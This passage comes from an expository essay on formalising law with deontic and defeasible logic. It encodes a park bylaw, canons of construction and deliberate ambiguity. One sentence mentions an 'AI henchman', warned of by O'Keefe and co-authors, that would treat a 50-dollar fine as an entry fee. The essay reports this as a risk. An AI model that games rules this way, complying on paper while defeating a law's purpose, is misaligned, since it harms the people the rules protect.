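The remaining difficulty is when to conclude that the driver ought to pay, unconditionally. Under factual detachment, the fact e and the conditional duty O(f | e) yield Of. Under deontic detachment, the duty O¬e and the conditional duty O(¬f | ¬e) yield O¬f. Accepting both brings the contradiction back, so logicians disagree about which to keep. Unrestricted factual detachment gives a bad result in an example from James Forrester, where Doe ought to kill his mother gently if he is going to kill her. The mere fact that he will kill her would then create a duty to do it gently. Deontic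 detachment alone can't establish that the driver ought to pay. A common compromise, described by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, allows factual detachment only once the condition is settled. The driver then ought to pay, because nobody can undo the car's entry into the park, but Doe has no duty to kill gently while he can still refrain from killing.

Exceptions cause a separate problem for systems that rank worlds. John Horty gives an example from table manners. You ought not to eat with your fingers, but if you are served asparagus, you ought to. Nobody eats with their fingers in any of the best worlds, but people do in the best of the worlds where asparagus is served. So the best worlds contain no asparagus, and the logic implies that nobody ought to be served it. In such a system, clauses 1 and 3 of the bylaw would forbid emergency calls for the same reason.

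*Defeasible Conditional Obligation in a Two-tiered Preference-based Semantics (Extended Version)* (Parent, 2026) fixes this with two rankings, one for how good a world is and one for how normal it is. An overridden duty no longer counts as broken, so a world where people eat asparagus with their fingers is as good as one where they eat soup with a spoon. The general rule against eating with fingers also survives, because the logic tests it only in the most normal worlds, which contain no asparagus. A conditional duty O(B | A) holds if, for some most-normal world with A and B, no most-normal world with A but without B is at least as good. This approach requires someone to write down what is normal, for instance that most vehicles are not answering emergency calls, and statutes rarely contain such statements.

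A logic for law also has to distinguish exceptions from breaches. *A logic for default deontic reasoning* (2025) illustrates the difference with rules about garden fences. Fences are forbidden, but a dog owner must have one, and anyone who puts up a forbidden fence must make it white. The dog owner's duty overrides the ban, while the duty to make the fence white applies when someone breaches the ban. Similarly, clause 3 of the bylaw is an exception, and clause 2 applies after a breach. Software that confuses the two will either fine exempt ambulances or treat a car's breach as permitted.

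Input/output logic stores each norm as a pair, a condition and a duty, instead of ranking worlds. It takes the facts as input and outputs the duties. It doesn't need to treat norms as true or false, which avoids an old worry that commands are neither. According to Parent, systems built on explicit norms like these handle exceptions well, while systems that rank worlds are particularly good at handling breaches. Parent also proves that the duties in the new semantics can be translated faithfully into a version of input/output logic. But Robaldo and Liga point out that input/output logic has no operator linking a duty to its penalty. As far as they know, defeasible deontic logic is the only modern deontic logic that has one.

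### Defeasible deontic logic

This is the logic behind SPINdle and behind the language that Witt and colleagues' coders used for the Australian Copyright Act. *Legislating World-Model-Based Planning with Legal Reasoning* (2026) uses it to encode laws for robots. Governatori, Olivieri and colleagues (2012), in *Computing Strong and Weak Permissions in Defeasible Logic*, set out a version with duties and permissions. Governatori, Rotolo and Riveret (2018), in *A Deontic Argumentation Framework based on Deontic Defeasible Logic*, add rules about what counts as what, which the bylaw needs. An encoding has these parts:

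- Facts, such as `car` or `enter`, describe the case.
- Constitutive rules, with the arrow ⇒c, classify things. For example, `car ⇒c vehicle` means that a car counts as a vehicle.
- Prescriptive rules, with the arrow ⇒O, create duties and prohibitions.
- Permissive rules, with the arrow ⇒P, grant permissions.
- The superiority relation, written >, ranks particular rules against each other. If r3 > r1, then r3 wins when they conflict.

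There are also defeaters, which block a conclusion without supporting any other, and some versions have strict rules, which allow no exceptions.

The conclusion of a prescriptive rule can be a chain of duties. In `a ⊗ b`, the first duty is `a`, and if someone breaches it, `b` becomes a duty. A chain can have as many steps as the law provides.

To prove that q is a duty, the software first looks for a prescriptive rule for q whose conditions all hold. If q comes later in a chain, every duty before it must be in force and broken. Then it collects every rule for ¬q, including permissive rules and defeaters. Each of these must either fail one of its own conditions or lose to a stronger rule for q that does apply. Only a prescriptive rule can beat a permissive rule or a defeater. If even one opposing rule survives, the software does not derive the duty. (A duty that is already among the facts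 needs no proof.)

The test for a permission is similar, but it starts from a permissive rule, which only prescriptive rules can oppose. The software can therefore prove both that a person may enter and that they may stay out.

### The bylaw in full

```
c1: car ⇒c vehicle
c2: motorcycle ⇒c vehicle
c3: emergency_vehicle ⇒c vehicle

r1: vehicle ⇒O ¬enter ⊗ remove
r2: vehicle ⇒O ¬enter ⊗ pay_50
r3: emergency_vehicle, on_call ⇒P enter

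r3 > r1
r3 > r2
```

Clause 2 needs two chains because it imposes two duties at the same time. In a single chain, `¬enter ⊗ remove ⊗ pay_50`, the driver would owe money only after failing to remove the car, so someone who drove in and straight out would pay nothing. The last two lines add the ranking that the bylaw leaves unstated.

Suppose a car drives in. The facts are `car` and `enter`.

```
1. vehicle       by c1; no rule opposes it
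2. O ¬enter      by r1; r3 opposes it but does not apply
3. O remove      by r1, because the car entered despite line 2
4. O pay_50      by r2, for the same reason
```

The duty in line 2 remains in force even though the car entered. The logic treats this as a breach, whereas a simpler system might find a contradiction or delete the duty. The logic also avoids Chisholm's contradiction. The background rule about people who stay out becomes `¬enter ⇒O ¬pay_50`, and its condition is false because this car entered. The duty to stay out cannot trigger this rule, which applies only if the car actually stayed out. A rule triggered by the duty would need `O ¬enter` among its conditions.

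Next, an ambulance arrives on a call. The facts are `emergency_vehicle`, `on_call` and `enter`.

```
1. vehicle              by c3
2. P enter              by r3, which outranks r1 and r2
3. O ¬enter fails       r3 opposes it, and nothing outranks r3
4. O remove fails       the first duty in r1 is not in force
5. O pay_50 fails       the first duty in r2 is not in force
```

The same ambulance returning from lunch would owe 50 dollars, because r3 would not apply. If the encoder had written r3 as a duty, with ⇒O, and ranked it above the ban, every ambulance on a call would have had a duty to drive through the park.

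In the third case, a driver has removed the car but has not paid. The facts are `car`, `enter`, `remove` and `¬pay_50`. The software derives the same three duties as for the first car and can now compare them with the facts. The driver broke the ban, fulfilled the duty to remove the car, and broke the duty to pay. No further duty follows, because the chain in r2 has ended and the bylaw doesn't cover unpaid charges. If the council added a late charge of 75 dollars, the encoder would extend the chain to `¬enter ⊗ pay_50 ⊗ pay_75`, and the software would derive the new duty. For laws that leave the consequence to a judge, Robaldo and Liga suggest ending the chain with a placeholder for "to be decided".

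This case depends on knowing that the driver hasn't paid. Versions of the logic differ on what to do when the facts are incomplete. In the 2012 version by Governatori and colleagues, the next duty in a chain takes effect unless the facts show that someone kept the earlier one. That is sensible for payments, where a driver can produce a receipt, but not for clause 1. If the facts contain `car` and nothing about where the car is, the owner owes 50 dollars even if it is in a garage. To prevent this, the encoder would have to record that every absent car stayed out. The 2018 version avoids the problem by requiring an argument that the earlier duty was broken. The encoder's choice of version therefore sets the burden of proof, which lawyers would not normally leave to a software default.

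These rules also don't represent time. They omit "at once" from clause 2, so the software can't distinguish a driver who hasn't paid yet from one who never will.

### Two kinds of permission

The ambulance has a strong permission to enter because a rule expressly grants it. The delivery robot has only a weak permission, which exists because nothing forbids it to enter. No constitutive rule classifies the robot as a vehicle, so the ban doesn't apply and the software cannot prove a duty to stay out. Standard deontic logic has a single permission operator, P, so it cannot represent the difference between strong and weak permission.

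The difference affects other rules. Suppose the council adds a speed limit for anything that may enter, and the encoder writes `P enter` as its condition. In the 2012 version by Governatori and colleagues, only a strong permission satisfies this condition. The speed limit would therefore apply to the ambulance but not the robot, probably the opposite of what the council would want.

Governatori and Mullins give an invented tax law in which weak permission matters. The first section requires people who live in Italy for more than 183 days to pay tax there on their worldwide income. The second exempts citizens of countries with a tax treaty. Under the third, people who are exempt for any other reason and choose not to pay in Italy must declare where they do pay. The third section applies to people the first never covered, and their permission not to pay is weak.

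### When payment makes up for a breach

With the ⊗ operator, breaking one duty triggers a second, and fulfilling the second makes up for the breach. Governatori and colleagues use a contract under which a customer must pay within seven days, or pay 5 per cent interest, or failing that 10 per cent. A customer who ends up paying 10 per cent has broken two rules if the duties are written separately. When ⊗ joins them in one chain, that customer has complied with the contract, though to a lower degree than by paying on time.

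That is a natural way to read a late-payment clause. In the park it is more doubtful. As encoded above, a driver who enters, leaves at once and pays has complied with the bylaw, so the 50 dollars works like an entry fee. The AI henchman that O'Keefe and his co-authors warn about would see it exactly this way. An encoder who thinks the payment is a punishment should replace r2 with a rule that leaves the breach standing:

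```
r2: vehicle, O ¬enter, enter ⇒O pay_50
```

The second half of r1 needs the same change. The driver then still owes 50 dollars, but paying no longer makes the trip compliant. The bylaw's wording doesn't determine which encoding is correct, yet a robot that plans its route by checking whether it will end up compliant could behave quite differently under the two.

Governatori and colleagues also use ⊗ to link an Australian ban on lending or other credit activity without a licence to its civil penalty of 2,000 penalty units. Their encoding leaves out the criminal penalty in the same section, which includes two years' imprisonment. Adding it with ⊗ would treat a prison term as a way of complying, which would be strange.

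### The cost of computing conclusions

Governatori and colleagues prove that the time needed to compute every duty and permission in defeasible deontic logic grows only in proportion to the size of the encoding. Their proof builds on Maher's result for the logic without duties, in *Propositional Defeasible Logic has Linear Complexity*. Size is the number of rules plus the number of times basic statements appear in them, so the six rules of the bylaw have a size of 21. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (2022) reports that the time is also linear for a version that includes constitutive rules.

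These results cover rules without variables. The bylaw encoding above concerns one vehicle on one occasion. A rule about every driver, vehicle and hour stands for a separate variable-free rule for each combination, so 1,000 drivers, 1,000 vehicles and 24 hours give 24 million rules. A program may be able to avoid generating most of them, but the linear result doesn't guarantee that.

### Does each repair only suit its own examples?

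The asparagus, the fences and the gentle murderer may suggest that logicians revise each system to handle the latest example, then find another it can't handle. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that different contrary-to-duty paradoxes may need different solutions. It describes how José Carmo and Andrew Jones listed nine requirements for a good solution, such as keeping the rules consistent and avoiding the pragmatic oddity, and built a system that meets all nine by separating ideal duties from actual ones. But the encyclopedia objects that "ought" doesn't seem to have two meanings, and that it is unclear which kind of duty should guide action, which an agent at the park gate would need to know.

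Defeasible deontic logic also has limitations. It avoids Ross's paradox partly because these versions allow only basic statements and their negations as duties, so nobody can write "remove the car or burn it". The same restriction prevents anyone from directly writing a sensible duty to pay online or at the gate, so the encoder has to invent a statement such as `pay_50` and add constitutive rules for the ways of paying. According to Robaldo and Liga, the logic also uses a limited form of closure called rule conversion. If bicycles count as vehicles, a duty to buy a bicycle yields a second duty to buy a vehicle, with no penalty attached to the second. Since killing gently counts as killing, the same step would derive a duty to kill from a duty to kill gently. The definitions in the 2012 and 2018 versions don't include this step, so an engineer can leave it out, but a product description that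 says only "defeasible deontic logic" doesn't show which version the product uses.

In practice, legal drafting uses a small number of patterns, so Governatori and Mullins ask which inferences a logic must get right for legal work rather than trying to solve every paradox. One of their examples is a real shipping dispute. A company planned to use two vessels, the Super Servant 1 and the Super Servant 2, for two contracts, and the second vessel sank. The company could no longer perform both contracts, yet the court held it in breach of the one it dropped and ordered damages. Governatori and Mullins conclude that both duties should stand, each with damages as the next step in its chain. A logic that cancelled one duty because the company couldn't perform both would get the case wrong.

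The patterns are well chosen, but the argument rests on a few examples. Governatori and Mullins don't count how often each pattern appears in real statutes. Kaewsawee et al. (2026), in *PolicyKG*, call defeasible deontic logic the established response to the paradoxes of Chisholm and Ross. Their system for encoding institutional policies records which rule overrides which but leaves the defeasible reasoning to other software.

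On balance, the reply is the better argument for a text like the park bylaw, because bans with exceptions and penalties are far more common in legislation than rules about how gently to murder someone. The reply also suggests choosing a version by testing it. Before trusting an encoding, an engineer can run it on cases where someone complies, someone breaks the rule, an exception applies, and a fact is missing. The last test would have caught the mistaken conclusion that the owner owes 50 dollars for a car in the garage.

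## How can canons of construction be written as formal rules?

The encoding of the park bylaw lets the delivery robot in because none of its classification rules mentions robots. The missing line would be short:

```
c4: robot ⇒c vehicle
```

Whether to add it depends on how to read "other vehicle" in clause 1, which is the kind of question the canons of construction are used to answer. Several researchers have therefore written the canons as defeasible rules too, whose conclusions are about how to read a phrase.

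### From a maxim to a rule

Walton, Sartor and Macagno (2016), in *An Argumentation Framework for Contested Cases of Statutory Interpretation*, use one template for every canon. They call the result an argumentation scheme, meaning a standard pattern of argument that supports its conclusion but stays open to challenge. Their running example is *Dunnachie v Kingston-upon-Hull City Council*, in which an unfairly dismissed worker sought compensation for humiliation and distress as well as for lost money. The statute told the tribunal to consider the worker's "loss". The employer argued from ordinary meaning:

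```
Canon:        if reading a phrase as M fits ordinary language,
              then the phrase should be read as M
Application:  reading "loss" as "financial loss" fits ordinary language
Conclusion:   "loss" should be read as "financial loss"
```

Replacing "fits ordinary language" with "fits technical usage", "serves the statute's purpose" or "fits precedent" produces a different canon. Negative canons have the same form but reject a reading, for instance because it would make some of the statute's words redundant. Legal theorists have listed many kinds of interpretive argument that can be put into the template. One list that Walton and colleagues use has eleven, and another, which partly overlaps with it, has fourteen.

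The application line needs its own argument. To show that a reading fits ordinary language, someone has to establish that people commonly understand the word that way, and the template includes no method for doing this.

Sartor adds in *A logical analysis of argumentation in statutory interpretation* that many disputes don't need a complete definition. An interpreter can claim just that a phrase should be read as including or excluding some class of things. In the park example, we only need to know whether "other vehicle" includes delivery robots. Anyone encoding these claims has to be careful with "not", because denying that the phrase includes all delivery robots is weaker than saying that it excludes all of them. For example, the council might have meant to ban heavy robots and allow light ones.

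### "Ought to be read" or "best read"

In *Deontic Defeasible Reasoning in Legal Interpretation*, Rotolo, Governatori and Sartor (2015) treat a canon as support for a deontic claim that a text ought to be, or may be, interpreted in a certain way. They offer two variants of defeasible logic for such claims. Someone encoding a provision can assign a whole sentence as its meaning or interpret its parts. The simpler variant takes the whole-sentence approach, according to Malerba, Rotolo and Governatori (2016), who restate that variant in a shortened form in *Interpretation Across Legal Systems*.

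In the restated version, a reading is admissible if an applicable canon supports it and every canon for a rival reading either fails to apply or loses to a stronger one. A reading is obligatory if it is the only admissible one. The example is article 575 of the Italian penal code, which punishes anyone who causes the death of an *uomo*, a man, with at least 21 years in prison. Suppose the victim is a woman:

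```
lit: ⇒I  article 575 covers killing an adult male

coh: victim_is_woman, constitution_protects_all_persons
     ⇒I  article 575 covers killing any person

coh > lit
```

The arrow ⇒I marks a rule about interpretation. `lit` is the literal reading and has no conditions, so it applies by default. `coh` is an argument from coherence with the constitution's equality article, which the courts must already read as covering all persons. Both rules apply, but `coh` outranks `lit`, so the article being interpreted ought to be read as covering any person.

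Malerba and colleagues call this a toy scenario. If the victim is a man, `coh` doesn't apply and the software returns to the literal reading. The killer goes to prison either way, but lawyers don't normally think the meaning of an article depends on the victim's sex. An encoder could remove that condition.

The word "may" also gives a court less choice here than it seems to. If two canons support different readings and nobody has ranked them, each blocks the other and neither reading is admissible. The court can choose only between canons that lead to the same reading.

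In Walton and colleagues' formal model, the conclusion is instead that the *best* interpretation of "loss" in this statute is financial loss, with no claim about what anyone is obliged to do. They had used obligations in earlier work but chose to change. Sartor worked on both versions, so the difference is more a design choice than a dispute between schools of thought.

The "best reading" version connects easily to an encoding of the statute. Walton and colleagues add a strict rule, one without exceptions, that turns the best reading into a classification: if the best interpretation of "loss" is financial loss, then a person has a loss under the statute exactly when they have a financial loss. The line `c4` does the same for the robot at the park gate, which mainly needs the classification. The "ought" version suits other tasks, such as checking whether an official has broken a duty by choosing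 an inadmissible reading.

### Challenging a reading

Each scheme comes with three critical questions, which help an opponent find its weak points:

1. What other interpretations of the phrase should be considered?
2. What reasons are there for rejecting them?
3. What reasons are there for thinking one of them is better, or just as good?

To defeat the argument, an opponent has to name an alternative and offer some evidence for it, not just ask a question. The opponent can dispute a premise, argue for an incompatible conclusion, or show that the canon doesn't apply in this setting. For example, if a statute uses a word in a technical context, the canon of ordinary meaning may not apply to it. Showing this doesn't refute the ordinary reading, which another canon might still support.

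Walton and colleagues test the schemes on an English dispute about student grants. Local authorities had to give grants to students who had been "ordinarily resident" in the United Kingdom for three years. The question was whether people who had come to the country to study could count their years of study.

The Court of Appeal held that the students were not ordinarily resident. Immigration law let them stay only to study, and the judges thought the Education Act should be read consistently with it. In the model, this is an argument from context: a related statute excludes residence for study from ordinary residence, so the Education Act should be read as excluding it too.

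The House of Lords unanimously reversed the decision. Walton and colleagues model its reasoning as an argument from Parliament's intention, supported by ordinary meaning. In everyday use, "ordinarily resident" includes people who live somewhere to study. There was no sign that Parliament wanted to exclude them, so excluding them would conflict with its intention. The phrase should therefore be read as including them.

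The model shows the clash clearly but doesn't rank one scheme above the other, so it doesn't explain why the Lords' argument should win. The judgment partly explains this, because the Lords found nothing in the Immigration Act that gave guidance on the Education Act. That finding can be modelled as an attack on a premise of the argument from context, which works only if the two statutes are related in the right way.

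Disputing a premise can resolve a conflict between arguments without ranking them. In *Dunnachie*, both sides could cite precedent. An earlier case, *Norton Tool*, had limited "loss" to money, while a remark by Lord Hoffmann in *Johnson v Unisys* suggested that it could cover emotional harm. The legal philosopher Neil MacCormick argued that the remark was not a binding precedent, because it was unnecessary to the decision in *Johnson* and other courts had not followed it. Walton and colleagues enter these reasons in Carneades, a system that works out which conclusions hold given the premises an audience accepts. The argument from *Johnson* loses a premise and fails, so only the argument from *Norton Tool* remains.

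They also model the same point another way, by treating *Johnson* as a weaker kind of precedent and ranking it below *Norton Tool*. Both versions give the same answer, but in the first, the judgement is an ordinary premise, so a reader who checks only the ranking would miss it.

### Rules about rules, and reading another country's law

Some legal rules are about other rules. A statute may give a minister power to amend regulations, and the Italian constitution prevents any Italian norm from prescribing capital punishment. Olivieri, Governatori and colleagues (2022), in *Deontic Meta-Rules*, represent these as meta-rules, which can have whole rules among their conditions or as their conclusions. With the arrow ⇒M for a meta-rule, the basic form is:

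```
m: a ⇒M (r: b ⇒ c)
```

If `a` holds and nothing defeats the meta-rule `m`, the software adds rule `r` to the system and can use it to draw further conclusions. A meta-rule can also keep a rule out of the system. Olivieri and colleagues allow only one level of nesting, so a meta-rule can't contain another meta-rule. They say deeper nesting is rare in real applications, and that it is unclear whether the computation would stay manageable with it.

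Malerba and colleagues use meta-rules for courts that must apply foreign law. An Italian court, for example, is supposed to read the foreign statute as the foreign court would, while also protecting the coherence of Italian law. These aims can conflict, and a canon that carries great weight in one country may carry little in the other.

The example freely adapts a real case. A Cameroonian woman asked an Italian court to declare an Italian man the father of her daughter. Under article 340 of Cameroon's civil code, she had to sue within two years after either the cohabitation ended or the man stopped contributing to the child's *entretien* (support) and education. The court therefore had to decide what counts as *entretien*. The example assumes that a literal reading in Cameroon covers even occasional support. For children under 14, a purposive reading requires regular support, but Cameroon's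 courts prefer the literal one. Italian law has a similar word, *mantenimento*, which means regular support when read together with the Italian constitution's article on parents' duties.

```
cam1: ⇒I  entretien means any support, even occasional
cam2: child_under_14 ⇒I  entretien means regular support

m:    italian_constitution_on_parents ⇒M
      (ita1: child_under_14 ⇒I entretien means regular support)

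cam1 > cam2
ita1 > cam1
```

Under Cameroon's own rules, `cam1` wins and occasional support counts. The meta-rule `m` then brings in `ita1`, an argument from coherence with Italian law. Since `ita1` outranks `cam1`, the Italian court reads *entretien* as regular support. (The published list of facts leaves out the child's age, which `ita1` needs, so an encoder would have to add it.)

The Italian court departs from Cameroon's approach in the last line of the example, which places the coherence of Italian law above the duty to read the article as a Cameroonian court would. Nothing in the logic justifies that ranking, and a critic could reasonably reverse it.

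Malerba and colleagues also interpret the word without working out the deadline. If only regular support counts, the father's support arguably ended earlier, and the two-year period for bringing the claim would have expired earlier too. A reading borrowed from Italian law on parents' duties could then defeat the girl's case. Ranking canons by their source doesn't reveal this effect, so an encoder would have to run the whole statute under each reading.

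Foreign law creates problems beyond disagreement over a single word. The domestic court may not recognise a foreign legal institution, or a foreign rule may offend domestic public policy. Malerba (2017), in *Interpretive Interactions among Legal Systems and Argumentation Schemes*, supplies further schemes and critical questions for these cases.

### The robot under three canons

The same tools can encode the argument about the delivery robot. Suppose that the encoder makes three judgements. The things listed in clause 1 are machines that people ride, the robot counts as a vehicle in everyday speech because it moves on land, and the council wanted to protect children from fast, heavy machines. Each judgement triggers one canon:

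```
eg: list_names_ridden_machines
    ⇒I  "other vehicle" excludes delivery robots

om: robot_fits_everyday_sense
    ⇒I  "other vehicle" includes delivery robots

pu: aim_is_child_safety
    ⇒I  "other vehicle" excludes delivery robots

m1: "other vehicle" includes delivery robots
    ⇒M  (c4: robot ⇒c vehicle)
```

`eg` is *ejusdem generis*, `om` is ordinary meaning and `pu` is purpose. The meta-rule `m1` carries the result into the encoding of the bylaw.

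Suppose the encoder is a textualist and puts ordinary meaning first, with `om > eg` and `om > pu`. The software then reasons as follows:

```
1. "other vehicle" includes delivery robots   by om, which outranks eg and pu
2. c4 joins the encoding                      by m1
3. vehicle                                    by c4
4. O ¬enter                                   by r1, the ban in clause 1
```

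The robot has to go around the park.

A purposivist encoder could keep every rule and write `pu > om` instead. Line 1 then fails, because `om` no longer beats all its rivals. "Other vehicle" excludes delivery robots, `c4` is not added to the encoding, and no ban applies. Writing `eg > om` has the same effect. If the encoder writes no ranking, the software derives neither reading and `c4` is again not added, so the robot drives in even though nobody has decided that it may.

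The ranking isn't the only thing that matters. If the council's aim was to keep business traffic off the paths, the purpose rule points the other way and its conclusion becomes "includes". With the other two judgements unchanged, the results are:

| Canon ranked first | Aim is child safety | Aim is to keep out business traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary meaning | Robot stays out | Robot stays out |
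| *Ejusdem generis* | Robot may enter | Robot may enter |
| Purpose | Robot may enter | Robot stays out |

The judgements behind the other two canons can also be disputed, and reversing either one reverses its canon's conclusion. Each of the three judgements can go either way, which gives eight combinations. In two of them, all the canons agree, so their ranking makes no difference. In the other six, the highest-ranked canon determines what happens to the robot.

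### Do the canons come in opposed pairs?

The American law professor Karl Llewellyn wrote in *Remarks on the Theory of Appellate Decision and the Rules or Canons* (1950) that "there are two opposing canons on almost every point". He listed them in two columns headed "thrust" and "parry", terms from fencing. In his first pair, the thrust is that a statute cannot go beyond its text, and the parry is that it may be implemented beyond its text to achieve its purpose.

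Llewellyn thought that several technically correct answers are usually available, and that a court chooses among them according to its traditions, the temper of its judges and what makes sense in the situation. A lawyer therefore has to "sell" a reading by means other than the canon. Llewellyn also discussed "vehicle", the word at issue in the park example. In a statute of 1840, he wrote, it can properly include an automobile, or a hydroplane without wheels, "when sense so suggests".

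If he is right, formalising the canons could make an arbitrary choice look rigorous. A person writing the rules who wants the robot allowed in the park can find a canon that permits it, rank that canon first and produce a valid proof.

Part of the answer is that many of Llewellyn's pairs consist of a general rule and an exception, so they don't contradict each other. One thrust is that courts will not extend statutes that depart from the common law, the law judges have built up through their decisions. The parry is that courts will read such statutes liberally if they are remedial, meaning that they aim to correct a defect in the law. Defeasible logic was built to express rules with exceptions like this, and most of the first eight parries contain a similar condition. But Llewellyn could reply that somebody still has to decide whether a statute is remedial, and many statutes fit that description.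 The first pair is also harder to treat as a rule with an exception, because nearly every statute has a purpose.

A formal model also makes the ranking explicit, so other people can challenge it. The ranking can even be the conclusion of an argument, as in Walton and colleagues' example from the Italian Court of Cassation. The court had traditionally read *danno* (loss) in the civil code as financial loss, but later extended it to damage to health. In the model, an argument from legal history supports the old reading, and an argument from substantive reasons, meaning goals of fundamental importance to the legal order, supports the new one. A separate rule ranks the second argument higher because it serves constitutional values. Someone who disagrees can dispute that rule directly instead of objecting that the court chose the canon it preferred.

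This reply seems stronger for AI agents than for judges. A judge can decide what makes sense and write the ranking afterwards, so a model of the judgment may contain the judge's justification but not the actual reason for the decision. A robot's maker has to fix the ranking before the robot reaches the gate, and outsiders can test it on cases the maker didn't have in mind. But a fixed ranking will sometimes give a foolish result that a sensible judge would have avoided, and Llewellyn thought courts should keep the freedom to avoid such results.

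### What the encoder still has to supply

Someone has to supply the models with a ranking, and legal traditions provide only fragments of one. Walton and colleagues cite the German scholars Alexy and Dreier for the rule that ordinary meaning takes priority over technical meaning in criminal law. An encoder can write this as a rule that if the statute is criminal, ordinary meaning outranks technical meaning. *Case Frames and Case-Based Arguments in Statutory Interpretation* (2024) distinguishes directives of procedure, which set the order in which to apply the canons, from directives of preference, which make some arguments stronger by default. *Pragmatic maxims and presumptions in legal interpretation* suggests tracing each canon back to its underlying presumption, which could give people a common basis for comparing canons. Even together, these sources don't give an engineer a complete ranking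 for the park example. Any rule that justifies a ranking can also conflict with another rule, so at some point the encoder has to stipulate a ranking without further justification.

The judgement that a canon applies is just as important and easier to overlook. In the park example, the encoder enters `aim_is_child_safety` as a bare fact, although the bylaw doesn't state its aim. Arguments about Parliament's intention have the same weakness. Sartor shows that an encoder can build one from ordinary meaning, by assuming that lawmakers used "loss" in its everyday sense, or from purpose, by assuming that they used it to advance the statute's goals. The first argument supports only financial loss, while the second also supports injury to feelings.

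A ranking doesn't correct for weak evidence, either. The formal model of Walton and colleagues compares two conflicting arguments by the last defeasible rule in each, which here is the canon. If ordinary meaning ranks first, an argument based on a doubtful guess about how people use "vehicle" will beat an argument from purpose based on clear minutes of the council's debate. To prevent this, someone has to challenge the guess, for example with a survey of local speakers. The robot can't run that survey at the gate, so its maker would have to settle the question in advance or leave it to a language model that has the canon as an instruction.

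## How can a system keep a legal ambiguity open and still decide a case?

When nobody ranked the three canons, the software derived neither reading of "other vehicle", so the delivery robot drove into the park by default. It would have done the same if nobody had offered any argument about robots. Lawyers treat a tie between two good arguments differently from an absence of arguments, and the council may have wanted a tie.

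### Why lawmakers leave texts unclear

*Language, Law, and Logic* (Allen, 1980) gives four legitimate reasons for a drafter to write unclearly: to reach a political compromise, to leave later decision-makers some flexibility, to delegate a decision, or to postpone it. Layman Allen, a law professor at the University of Michigan, accepted these reasons even though he worked for decades to make legal drafting more precise.

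Members of the park council might all want cars and motorcycles kept out, some for the sake of children and others to stop business traffic. The phrase "other vehicle" lets them pass a bylaw without settling which reason is right. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls this an "incompletely theorized agreement", in which people who disagree about basic values still agree about particular cases. *On Ambiguity and the Expressive Function of Law* (Casanovas, 2025) uses Sunstein's idea to argue that ambiguity and vagueness are part of how regulation works, because abstract principles become specific only when someone applies them.

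Other ambiguities are drafting accidents. Clause 2 says that the driver must "remove it at once and pay 50 dollars", which leaves unclear whether the payment is also due at once. A council seems to have no reason to want this ambiguity. Allen had the impression that lawyers tend to leave word meanings open on purpose and sentence structure open by mistake, though he said that this still needed testing.

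Allen considered a deliberately unclear sentence well drafted, and asked analysts to judge whether the drafter probably intended the uncertainty. Often they can't tell from the text. He proposed putting a small "a" after a term to mark deliberate ambiguity, but admitted that some drafters would rather not tell their readers that it was deliberate.

### How many readings can one sentence have?

Allen (1957) originally aimed to remove ambiguity, and in *Symbolic Logic* proposed a drafting style halfway between ordinary prose and logical notation. Routen and Bench-Capon (1991) point out that formalising a law this way forces the encoder to choose one interpretation. Allen began listing the alternative interpretations to make that choice visible, and his favourite example was the word "unless".

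Suppose the council had merged clauses 1 and 3 into "No vehicle shall enter the park unless it is answering a call". On the weakest reading, this bans vehicles that are not answering a call and leaves the others to the rest of the law. Stronger readings also cover vehicles that are answering a call. One expressly permits an ambulance on a call to enter, and another obliges it to drive through the park. Allen distinguishes four ways to read the ban and nine ways to read the sentence's effect on vehicles answering a call (including no effect), so the sentence has 36 readings.

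Allen found the same sentence form in the US Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which says that no person shall introduce a new drug into interstate commerce unless an approval is in effect. Under the last of those readings, the Act would require companies to sell every drug they got approved.

Allen's best-known figure is that "unless" has more than 4,000 senses. To reach it, he first joins two bans containing "unless" with "and". The resulting sentence has 68 readings if a court reads both halves the same way, and 2,064 if it may read each half differently. Replacing "and" with "or" gives another 2,064. The total therefore combines the readings of two different sentences, and it assumes a court would be willing to give "unless" two different meanings in the same sentence.

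Allen and Saxon (1988), in *Exploring Computer-Aided Generation of Questions for Normalizing Legal Rules*, use a more ordinary example: "Applicants shall register unless they are minors." The rule might not cover minors at all, or it might mean that they need not register, that they must not register, or that some other consequence applies to them. "Shall register" might impose only a duty, or it might give applicants a legal power that they must use, or one that they may use. Together, these possibilities give the sentence at least 12 readings.

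An analyst had to work out these alternative readings. One of Allen and Saxon's programs helped the analyst mark the parts of a rule, and another rewrote the analyst's choices in standard forms. Allen and Saxon thought software might help write direct questions about a word, but that questions based on hypothetical cases could become too numerous to manage.

Later systems were meant to keep several readings available. In *More IA needed in AI*, Allen and Saxon (1991) objected that legal expert systems contained only one of many possible interpretations, and described MULTINT, a prototype that helps people deal with the others. In *Legal interpretation in expert systems*, Poulin, Bratley and colleagues added higher-level rules that control which ordinary rules the software may use in a given run. The same system can then produce contradictory readings of a provision, each complete and coherent.

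A long list of readings doesn't show which ones a lawyer could seriously argue for, and neither does a system that can run them all. Allen's lists also cover only the logical structure of a sentence, so they don't help with the meaning of the word "vehicle".

### Defensible and justified readings

Sartor (2023), in *Interpretation, Argumentation, and the Determinacy of Law*, sorts readings by what happens when the arguments for them conflict. An argument is labeled "in" if no argument that is "in" attacks it, and "out" if one does. When two arguments attack each other and nothing ranks one above the other, there are two consistent ways to assign the labels, and a different argument is "in" under each.

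A canon about lists and an argument from purpose both exclude the robot, while an argument from ordinary meaning includes it. A consistent labelling either marks ordinary meaning "in" and the other two "out", or does the reverse. A reading is justified if every consistent labelling supports it, merely defensible if only some do, and rejected if none does. Here both readings are merely defensible. If nobody had argued that the robot was a vehicle, the reading that includes it would have been rejected.

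The conclusion that both readings are defensible is a definite result. Sartor treats it as a statement about a particular set of canons, reasons and rankings, and anyone can use logic to check whether it is true of that set. A program can therefore report it with as much confidence as it reports that 50 dollars is due for a car.

Some questions have a justified answer even when no single reading of the text is justified. In the dispute over whether "loss" covers hurt feelings, a dismissed worker who asks only for lost wages should win on either reading. A robot that goes around the park complies with the bylaw whether or not it is a vehicle. Software can look for such answers by running the case under each reading and keeping the conclusions that are the same under all of them.

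The result is only as good as the set of arguments behind it. If the encoder overlooks a precedent, the program may call a reading defensible although a court has already rejected it. Including every far-fetched argument, unranked, makes almost everything defensible. Sartor's labels are also all or nothing, so a tie between two strong arguments looks the same as a tie between two feeble ones. He leaves a version with probabilities to future work. (Entropy, a measure of how evenly a set of answers is spread, could at least show how far readers disagree.)

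### Containing a doubt or passing it on

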